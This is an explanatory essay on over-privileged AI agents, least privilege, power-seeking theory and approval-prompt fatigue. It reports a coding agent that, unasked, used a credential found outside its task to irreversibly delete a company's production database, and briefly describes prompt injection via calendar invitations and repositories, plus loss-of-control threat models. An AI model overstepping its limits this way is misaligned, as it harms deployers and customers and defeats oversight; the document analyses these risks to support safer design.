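# Why AI tools are given more power than they can safely handle, and whether AI systems seek power by default

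## Granting power and seeking power: the terms

AI agents are programs, most of them built on large language models, that choose and carry out actions through software tools. They read files, send messages, run code and place orders, and someone has to decide what each agent may access. One concern, from computer security, is that people give agents more access than the work needs. Another comes from the theory of AI risk, where some writers argue that a capable agent would seek access and resources on its own, almost regardless of its goal. These concerns are often mentioned together, but they are different, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for the other.

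A hypothetical case helps distinguish granting power from seeking it. A small architecture firm wants an assistant to read the office manager's calendar every morning and post a list of free meeting slots. The only button on the set-up screen connects the manager's whole workspace account, and the manager clicks it. Besides reading the calendar, the assistant can now read and send the manager's mail, delete shared drawings and share folders with outsiders.

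The manager is the deployer here, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to work and decides what it may access. The manager granted too much power at the moment of the click, regardless of how the assistant works inside. Whether the assistant seeks more power than it needs is a separate question. One has to watch it to find out, for example, whether it opens the mailbox when the calendar would do or asks for administrator rights, and so far in the story it has done nothing. The click is also no evidence for the much broader claim that every AI system has power as an instrumental goal, meaning that it has a reason to gain power because more power would help it achieve whatever other goals it has.

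A program can have power without seeking it. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file. On the ordinary operating systems of the day, it ran with the player's full authority, so it could have read the player's email and sold the contents.

### Permission and authority

A permission is a right to perform a type of action on a resource, such as reading a file or deleting a database. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word this way in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which contrasts permission to read with permission to write. Authority is broader and covers everything an agent can in fact do through its permissions, its tools and any credentials it can reach.

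Miller and Shapiro explain the difference between permission and authority with two users. Bob doesn't have permission to read the password file, but Alice does and sends him copies, so Bob has the authority to read it even though no access list shows this. Karp (2026) gave a shorter example in a mailing list reply to someone who found the two words nearly synonymous. If you have permission to call a service that updates a database when you call it, you have authority to change the database.

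The gap can be wide for AI agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, count every operation an agent can cause, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach, as part of its effective authority. If one of the architects' shared folders holds a text file with the password to the accounting system, the assistant's authority includes that system, even though the settings page lists only mail, calendar and files. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the right to approve someone else's access to it, which a review of permissions can also miss.

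### What the task needs

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it. Their main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. They listed it alongside a principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a program starts with no access and someone has to justify each addition. People notice when a system wrongly refuses access because something breaks, but wrongly allowed access can go unnoticed in normal use because everything still works.

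Miller and Shapiro found it unclear whether the 1975 rule meant least permission or least authority, and thought the difference enormous. For an agent it has to mean least authority, because the damage depends on what the agent can bring about, regardless of the permissions listed on a settings page. They also showed that how access is handed over strongly affects how much authority a program needs. The Unix command `cp` receives two file names, and because those names could refer to any file, it must be able to open every file its user can. The command `cat`, with its input and output redirected, can make the same copy using two files that are already open, so it needs no other access. An assistant that is connected to a whole account and told which calendar to read is like `cp`, while one given a link that opens only that calendar is like `cat`.

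Excess authority is the part of an agent's authority that its current task does not need. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. One skill tracks a user's working sessions. When a user asks for a graph of the last seven days, the agent needs to read some local records, but the skill also directs it to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect network settings and command history. Sending the report might be appropriate for a different request, so *SkillScope* judges each action against the request at hand. An action is over-privileged if the request does not authorise it, or if the task can be completed properly without it.

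An agent can hold excess authority without using it, so held and exercised excess need separate measures. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) measures exercised excess. It scores every action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing things, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, breadth of effect, and persistence afterwards. For each dimension, it takes the agent's highest score and subtracts the level the task needs. Negative results count as zero, so an agent cannot offset reading a secret by writing less than it was entitled to. A calendar assistant that only reads the calendar has an exercised excess of zero, even though the manager's click also gave it access to the mail, the files and the sharing rights. Only the assistant's own actions could raise its exercised excess above zero.

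### When authority is too much to handle safely

An agent may need a permission and still not be safe with it. A usable test is this: authority is beyond what an agent can safely handle when the expected harm from wrong use exceeds the benefit of holding it. Expected harm is a sum over the actions the agent is permitted to perform:

expected harm = Σ (chance of wrong use × damage if it happens)

Wrong use here means any use the deployer would not have wanted, whoever caused it. Harm and benefit have to be counted over the same period. The table gives invented figures for one year of using the calendar assistant.

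| Permitted action | Chance of wrong use in a year | Damage (dollars) | Expected harm (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the one calendar | 2% | 500 | 10 |
| Read all mail | 1% | 20,000 | 200 |
| Send mail as the manager | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Delete shared files | 0.5% | 40,000 | 200 |
| Open folders to outsiders | 0.2% | 30,000 | 60 |

Expected harm is 10 dollars if the assistant can access only the calendar and 520 dollars if it can access the whole account. Suppose the list of free slots saves the firm 600 dollars' worth of time. Giving access to the whole account then still has a net benefit of 80 dollars, so a manager who asks only whether the assistant is worth having will say yes. The manager has to assess each permission separately, because the four extra permissions add 510 dollars of expected harm and contribute nothing to the list.

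Permissions that today's task doesn't need may still have some benefit. Granting them all with one button saves a few minutes of set-up, and the manager may want the assistant to send invitations next month. If the right to send mail is worth more than 50 dollars a year for those reasons, it passes the test. This is a legitimate argument for broad access, but it is hard to extend to the right to delete drawings. A permission the task does need can also fail the test. An agent that pays invoices needs the right to pay, but if it has a 1% chance of making a 200,000-dollar mistake, the expected loss is 2,000 dollars. If it saves only 1,500 dollars of clerical work, it has more power than it can safely handle, even though it has no excess authority. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends cutting permissions to the minimum for the task, then weighing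 the benefits and risks of what remains.

Even if the assistant does nothing all year except list free slots, the 510 dollars stay in the sum, because the chance of wrong use doesn't depend only on its ordinary work. *Owner-Harm* (2026) separates harm that the agent causes directly from harm that an outsider causes by manipulating it. Outsiders usually do this through prompt injection, in which they plant text in material the agent will read and the model follows it as an instruction. A calendar is an easy place to plant such text because strangers can often send invitations. If an invitation tells the assistant to forward the manager's mail, the assistant can do so if it has access to the whole account, but not if it has access only to the calendar.

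Something close to this has happened. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant with a broad access token for GitHub, the site where programmers store code. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise one repository's open issues, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, across every repository the user can reach. Security researchers reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could steer such an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. An unused permission can also worsen other entries in the table because, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out, an agent with more authority is a more valuable target. An unused permission adds no risk only if the chance of its misuse is exactly zero. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that technical safeguards do not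 reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, so nobody can promise that at present.

The probabilities are the hard part of this calculation to estimate. Tu and Tu ran a small open model through 2,896 attempts at 500 test tasks and recorded excess-authority events in 4.56% of them. Training the model to prefer lower authority reduced the rate to 0.79%. At that lower rate, an assistant that runs on 250 mornings a year would produce about two such events, which makes the table's 1% a year look too low. The comparison is loose, though, because more than half of the attempts were at tasks the researchers classed as safety-heavy, commands counted even if the environment blocked them, and unneeded reads often do no harm.

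The lines of the table also depend on each other. An agent that can read all the mail can do limited damage if nothing can leave the account, but if it can also send mail or share folders, it can leak what it reads. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose charging agents for authority so that a combination costs at least as much as its parts, and more the closer it comes to a mix nobody should hold, such as private data, untrusted input and a channel to the outside. In the calendar case, taking away the sending and sharing rights would remove their 110-dollar charge and also lower the 200-dollar charge on the mail line.

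When many agents can cause losses at the same time, expected harm is still a correct average, but it is a poor guide to the worst day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a cap of 50,000 dollars per purchase, at a company willing to bear 250,000 dollars of exposure. A single price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once. Every purchase passed its own check, but the company's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. A deployer who could not survive the worst day therefore needs a stricter test than expected harm.

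### Goals and power-seeking

Nothing so far has required the assistant to have goals, but the theory of power-seeking does, and it distinguishes two kinds. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Staying in operation long enough to finish would be an instrumental goal for that AI.

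Instrumental convergence is the claim that some goals are useful as means to a very wide range of final goals. The relevant candidate here is power, which in this theory means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Bostrom's formal statement claims only that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue such goals, not that every AI system will. He also dislikes calling these goals "drives". People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to file them. The thesis is about what an agent has reason to do, and an agent can have such reasons without having any cravings.

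Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power beyond what the assigned task needs. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) measures this by setting the minimum resources and permissions a task requires, then checking how far the agent exceeds them. Its graders flag the excess whether or not the model has expressed any intention. Carlsmith's definition, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adopts, is stricter. It requires active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways the designers did not intend, and those efforts must result from the system's objectives. An agent might make itself an administrator because that is a common fix for an error message in its training data. It would exceed the minimum but might have no objective that power serves. A test that counts such cases can show that agents go beyond what their tasks need, but not why they do.

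Researchers who study loss of control, when people can no longer steer or stop AI systems, make a similar distinction. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls loss of control passive when people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and active when the systems themselves undermine control. Most research has focused on active scenarios. Yet *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people could also lose control by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems.

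Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, accepts that systems which do not seek power may do a lot of harm, but argues that this harm is easier to limit because they act only with the power they already have. The deployer decides what power to grant such a system and can take it back. A system that sought power would try to gain more, starting from whatever the deployer had already granted.

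## How new tools start with more access than the task needs

Deployers usually decide what an agent can access before it starts work, when they know least about what it will need. This is harder with a general-purpose agent because people rarely set one up for a single job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to connect a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Parkinson and colleagues add that new subgoals can emerge during a task, so even the person who wrote the request may not know what access it will require. In their example, a coding assistant needs only read access to summarise issues, but the user then asks it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

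Even a careful deployer grants too much access when one fixed grant has to cover every task. Suppose an agent handles ten kinds of task, and each needs the right to read a calendar plus two rights that no other task uses. The grant has to contain 21 rights, but any one task uses only three, so the other 18 are excess. Changing the grant for each task would remove the excess. Companies could not do that for their human staff, so they settled for access by job role, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026).

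The platform may also offer only coarse choices. A deployer might want to limit which tools an agent can see, when it may call each one, which recipients or amounts it may enter, how much data comes back, and what it can pass on to a sub-agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that current agent platforms provide only limited control of this kind. One of them, IronClaw, has four permissions for the tools it runs in isolation, including reading workspace files and calling other tools. Large cloud platforms have the opposite problem. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) counted more than 40,000 permissions across the main ones. Few people will pick the right dozen from a list that long, so the practical choice is a ready-made role that grants far too much access.

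Letting the agent use an existing account is quicker still. The agent then inherits all the access its owner has accumulated over the years, and the people who set up agents are often developers or administrators with a lot of access. A shared account can be worse, since it needs enough rights for everyone who uses it. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, quotes Randolph Barr, security chief at the vendor Cequence Security, who advises companies to ask whether each agent has its own defined access or just inherited its creator's. Barr says companies constantly miss this.

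Deployers also correct too little access far more reliably than too much because, as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, only a wrong refusal stops something from working. After a refusal, the deployer widens the grant until the error goes away, which shows that the tool has enough access but not whether it has more than it needs. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) found that administrators' fixes for these refusals introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of cases, often through trial and error.

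Software makers want to avoid refusals too. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* describes services that request every permission they might use so that they won't have to ask again. An agent could instead start with very little access and request more through approval prompts, but people tend to approve those without much checking. Whoever sets up the agent has to deal with a refusal right away, while any harm from excess access comes later and may fall on customers who had no say.

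### Excess access before AI agents

Giving tools more access than they need is not new. To show how rarely anyone achieves least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite findings that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged and that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Both figures match the original studies, but each needs some explanation.

A GitHub workflow is an automated job that runs, for example, whenever someone proposes a change to a project's code. *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. It classed a workflow as over-privileged if it could write to the repository instead of only reading it. GitHub gave workflows write access by default, and developers who wanted less could add a permissions field to the workflow's file. Only 900 workflows,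 or 0.2%, had that field, so the 99.8% classed as over-privileged were essentially those that had kept the default.

Developers had also had little time to change the setting, because GitHub (2021) introduced it in April 2021 and the researchers collected their list of repositories from activity up to July of that year. The researchers also didn't test whether each workflow needed write access. They found repositories by looking for events that GitHub's workflow bot had created, which favours workflows that act on the repository, and some of those probably did need it. So the 99.8% figure overestimates how many workflows had access they didn't need, but it is much better evidence that people leave defaults alone.

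GitHub's default was also a choice. Koishybayev and colleagues found that the built-in pipelines at GitLab, a rival service, could not write to the code unless a developer configured a key for that purpose. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called its default "too permissive" and switched to read-only for new enterprises, independent organisations and personal repositories. Existing ones kept their settings. New repositories inside an organisation copy the organisation's setting, so a new project could still get the old default. That June, GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still had write access they did not need, and released a tool that recommends minimum permissions.

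The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's 2023 report, which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. An identity is any account, including programs' accounts, which outnumbered people's by ten to one. Over 60% of identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. Over 50% were super admins, which can use every permission on every resource. A super admin who uses 400 different permissions sounds busy, but that is only 1% if the platform has 40,000. Because the percentage depends heavily on how many permissions the platform has, it is a poor guide to how much damage an account could do.

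Other measurements of permission use vary but are all low. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* put usage at 2%. Dark Reading reported 5.3% across users and roles, citing Permiso, a cloud security company, which also found that vendors of tools for checking cloud security settings used only 11% of the permissions their customers had given them. Microsoft sells software for trimming permissions and measured its own customers in the 2024 report, so I put little weight on the exact percentages.

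The usual figure for ordinary office software comes from Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which found that corporate workers used less than 4% of their access over 90 days. Oso, which sells authorisation software, covered 2.4 million users with 3.6 billion permissions, or about 1,500 each. It counts a permission as an action on a type of resource, so reading one customer record out of 500 counts as full use of the right to read customer records. In its worked example, a sales manager views 15 of 500 sales opportunities and edits three. She has used two of her eight permissions, or 25%, but opened only 3% of the records.

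An unused permission isn't always a mistake. A 90-day period can miss yearly work such as the annual accounts, and permission to restore a backup is worth having even in a year when nobody needs it. Oso says that companies grant broad access on purpose to avoid blocking work. But the workers completed their tasks in those 90 days without using 96% of their permissions. If an agent takes over one of those tasks along with the worker's account, all of that 96% is access the task doesn't need.

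### Why unused access is riskier with an agent

Most of these unused permissions do little harm while a person holds them. Oso says this is because people work slowly, mostly don't know what they are allowed to do, and can tell when something looks wrong. Agents work much faster, routinely test which actions are available, and may repeat or escalate an attempt that fails. In Oso's example, engineers can all delete entire projects but almost never delete anything. An agent asked to help one of them organise tasks inherits the right to delete every project in the system.

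An agent that is as careful as a person can still make far more mistakes because it works faster. Suppose one action in 100,000 is a mistaken deletion. An employee who takes 100 actions a day, 250 days a year, will make one such mistake every four years on average. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day over the same 250 days will make 25 a year. The same permission could easily pass the test of expected harm for the employee and fail it for the agent.

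Oso has less evidence for the other differences it describes between agents and people. It gives examples, such as an agent that deleted a production database, but doesn't measure how often agents probe their permissions. The comparison also leaves out that employees occasionally abuse their access out of greed or resentment. Still, the old arrangement depended on people leaving most of their access unused, and a company can't assume that an agent will do the same. Oso cites research by CyberArk, another security company, in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged access controls to agents as to people.

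### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, an AI agent with a permission the company had not noticed deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. The company's founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

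The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that lets a program send commands to a service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in Railway's API, including deleting volumes.

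Railway's system accepted the token and, after a single command, deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, so those were deleted too, and the latest backup Crane could restore was three months old. When rental customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, a Saturday, the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

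Railway eventually recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not say whether recovery was possible. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gave Railway's account and explained that the company also keeps offsite backups for disasters. The deletion command had made the backups look unavailable in the interface.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had complete control. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a single workspace or a single project, and a project token could be limited to one environment. Crane's token was the broadest kind. Abdelwahab conceded that the set-up process did not make the right choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance"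 led to more access than the work required. This closely resembles the office manager's single button for the whole workspace.

Crane still had a point. Apart from a login system for outside apps, Railway's options restricted where a token worked, but not what it could do there. A token for PocketOS's staging environment would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed to change the live service's domains, the token had to work in production, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token would have been prevented from deleting a volume.

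An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, argued that the failures were in governance and access, and that the AI was not the villain. I think the agent deserves more blame than that. It used a credential from outside its task, assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, and ran an irreversible command without being asked. These were errors regardless of what the token allowed. According to Crane, the agent's written rules also prohibited destructive commands unless a user requested them, but the rules were only text for the model to read and could not block a command.

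The agent's access made its errors so damaging. If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused the command. If Railway had delayed the deletion, Crane could have undone it, and if the backups had been somewhere Crane could reach, the company could have restored recent data on Friday evening. The agent's behaviour raised the expected harm by making wrong use more likely, but the token and the storage arrangements determined most of the damage. A more careful agent would have spared PocketOS the deletion that weekend, but the token would still have been in the file, where another agent or a thief could find it.

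When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" and listed the rules it had broken. This reply, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The command it sent is better evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation on request whether or not it matches what happened.

The case is also weak evidence of power-seeking. The agent picked up a credential that its task had not given it, and a test like the one Azarm and colleagues built would probably flag that as going beyond the minimum. But neither account describes the agent trying to keep the token or gain further access, and it used the token for a misguided repair. A person had created the token without knowing how much access it gave, and had left it where the agent could find it.

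Railway changed its API within days so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours and users can undo them until then. Deletions through its website already worked that way. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how users choose a token's scope. The delay greatly reduces the damage from a mistaken deletion but doesn't make one less likely. It would not help if an agent leaked the data, because nobody can undo a leak.

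### What surveys of agent access show

Most of the available figures on how common grants like these are come from companies that sell protection against the problem. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* presents a survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) of 202 technology and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Of those surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access.

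If both answers are right, at least 61% of respondents were confident without granting least privilege. The wording may explain some of this apparent contradiction. TechInformed reported that the 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident, and that the 33% refers to what new agents receive. Another 38% of respondents reported using broad standing access with periodic reviews, and some of them may believe that the reviews remove the excess. I doubt this explains the whole gap, because an agent can do damage in nine seconds and periodic reviews are slow to catch it.

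The 33% is also a share of respondents, not of agents as Alger's article reported. The survey cannot provide a share of agents because one respondent may have three agents and another 3,000. Some of the organisations were still evaluating agents. The sample leans towards North America, and 91% of respondents worked in technology functions, so they were often judging arrangements that they or their colleagues were responsible for. In the same survey, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or access, with 36% describing a near miss and 29% reporting a measurable impact.

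Teleport, which sells identity and access software, tried to connect access with harm in *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026). It commissioned telephone interviews with 205 infrastructure security leaders in December 2025. Among organisations with over-privileged AI systems, 76% had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that kept to least privilege. Teleport describes this as "4.5x fewer incidents", but the percentages measure how many organisations had any incident, not the number of incidents.

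Teleport does not make it entirely clear which organisations it counts as over-privileged. It defines them as those whose AI has more access than it needs, but it describes asking whether AI had more access than a human would get for the same work. Seven in ten said yes. If those are the same organisations, the overall incident rate should be about 58%. Teleport reports 59%, so they probably are. In that case the 17% incident rate is based on about 62 organisations, ten or eleven of which had an incident. Some of those 62 may well have been over-privileged too, since an agent with the same access as a human can inherit permissions the human never uses.

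The survey shows a correlation, which could have other causes. Companies that use AI heavily may grant it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Teleport similarly suggests that 84% of respondents in financial services reported incidents because these firms are probably further along in adopting AI. Hindsight may also matter, because a security chief who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to conclude that the AI had too much access.

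Heavy use would have to be a very strong factor to explain the gap alone. If access made no difference, and 85% of heavy users had incidents compared with 15% of light users, heavy users would have to make up 87% of the over-privileged group and only 3% of the other group to produce Teleport's figures. That is hard to believe, although hindsight and suspected incidents could account for part of the difference. I suspect that limiting access does prevent some incidents, but a company that cuts its agents' permissions should not expect its incident rate to fall from 76% to 17%.

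## Why people stop checking what they approve

A deployer who has given an agent too much access can still have a person review its actions. Deployers usually do this with an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. At PocketOS, a prompt showing the deletion command would have given someone the chance to refuse it. But a prompt helps only if the person reads the command, and people who answer a lot of prompts often stop reading them.

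People respond less and less to a signal that keeps arriving without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. A developer using a coding agent reads the first few prompts, which ask to list a folder or run some tests. Approving is right each time, and refusing only delays the work. After a few dozen prompts, the developer recognises the box and approves without reading the command. A dangerous command appears in the same box with the same button, so the developer approves it too.

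Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts in a day, and one of them would delete something valuable. Approving everything unread is right 99.5% of the time and takes about three minutes at one second per click. Reading every command properly might take 15 seconds each, or 50 minutes. If a careful reader recognises the dangerous command 80% of the time, and the developer's time costs 60 dollars an hour, the extra 47 minutes of reading are worthwhile whenever the damage would exceed about 58 dollars.

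Losing a production database easily meets that test. But the developer finds nothing in 199 of the 200 prompts, and doesn't know whether the other one contains a dangerous command until they read it. If only one prompt in 20,000 contains such a command, reading them all is worthwhile only when the damage would exceed about 5,800 dollars. Approving prompts without reading them may then be sensible for someone working on a disposable copy of a small project, but that person can carry the habit into more important work.

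An 80% chance of recognising the danger may also be an overestimate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few cases involved both). A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains, which the user can't know without opening it.

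Researchers found similar problems with older software. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) review studies in *Let the Agent Do It?* in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and in which Android users paid little attention to permissions and understood them poorly. A related problem is automation complacency, where people watch a machine less closely because it usually works. As Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, people also monitor automation less when they are busy with other tasks, and agents are largely meant to free people for other tasks. A more reliable agent could therefore make its users less watchful, although total harm might still fall because the agent would make fewer mistakes.

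### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a direct test of how well people catch dangerous commands. Until then, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had by default asked users before running commands or changing files. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

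The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
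| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the automated check alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. If the developer on the day with 200 prompts has a 17% chance of stopping a dangerous command during the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance after that, and the command is equally likely to come at any point, the overall chance of stopping it is 8%.

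The decline fits habituation, but even early in a session the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of that. They may have brought the habit from other work, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared much about a test environment. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Shorter sessions, for example, would help with fatigue but wouldn't help someone who can't tell what a command does.

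The testers' situation makes 13.6% an uncertain estimate for ordinary work. They were probably less careful because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving a deletion, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the vendor timed the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and some of the decline would be due to that difference between testers.

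Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or how closely they matched what the automated check looks for. The 89% is at least close to the result in Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which reported that the check caught 83% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions.

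Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that people won't stay safe by clicking "OK" every few steps. He points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. The finding that people approve most dangerous commands is harder to dismiss than the exact percentage, because even if developers were three times as alert on their own code as the testers were, they would still approve about six in ten.

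### What people approve in real use

Anthropic says Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It sees the high rate as a sign that many people click reflexively, though it also thinks most of the commands are safe. A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the commands were bad, so the approval rate alone can't show whether users are careful, and the experiment is much better evidence.

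Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

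This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be working on riskier systems. The way Anthropic selected the sessions could also skew the comparison. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious harm. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, but the comparison can't rule it out. Anthropic would need to assign the modes at random, or at least report harm as a share of all sessions.

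### How users remove the prompts

People who are tired of prompts can also turn them off. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that reviewing requests defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". The developer sometimes bypassed permissions altogether.

A less drastic option is a standing permission rule, which lets the agent take a whole class of actions without asking again. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same thing because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

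A narrow rule can make review better. If 150 of the day's 200 prompts ask to run the same test command, a rule that approves that command automatically leaves 50 prompts, which the developer can read in about 13 minutes. The rule still carries some risk, because an agent that can edit the tests can change what the command does. Allowing all Python programs also removes the 150 prompts, but it approves every Python program the agent might ever write on the evidence of 150 harmless runs. If the dangerous command is a Python program, it will now run without a prompt.

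When a developer tires of approving each command and sets a standing rule to allow them, the agent gets too much authority. It can then run those commands at any time without asking, even after the task that led to the rule is over. The developer may only have wanted the prompts to stop, without ever deciding that the agent should have this much power.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Without an automated check, those sessions would probably have had no check at all, so auto mode could make them safer even if it checked less well than a careful person would.

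On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Users who had set a different default kept it, and Enterprise customers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. Auto mode ignores standing rules that are broad enough to allow any code to run, and it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

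GitHub's experience with workflow permissions suggests that most people will keep the default they are given. Before August, the default required a person to approve each risky command, and many users gradually stopped requiring that approval. Now commands run without a person's approval unless the user asks for prompts or the automated check refers a decision to them.

### Studies of how people decide

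Salerno and colleagues, who are researchers outside Anthropic, also asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because the answers are self-reported and people who approve by reflex may not notice they are doing it.

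About 77% of the same practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous command looks routine, as `python3 setup.py` does.

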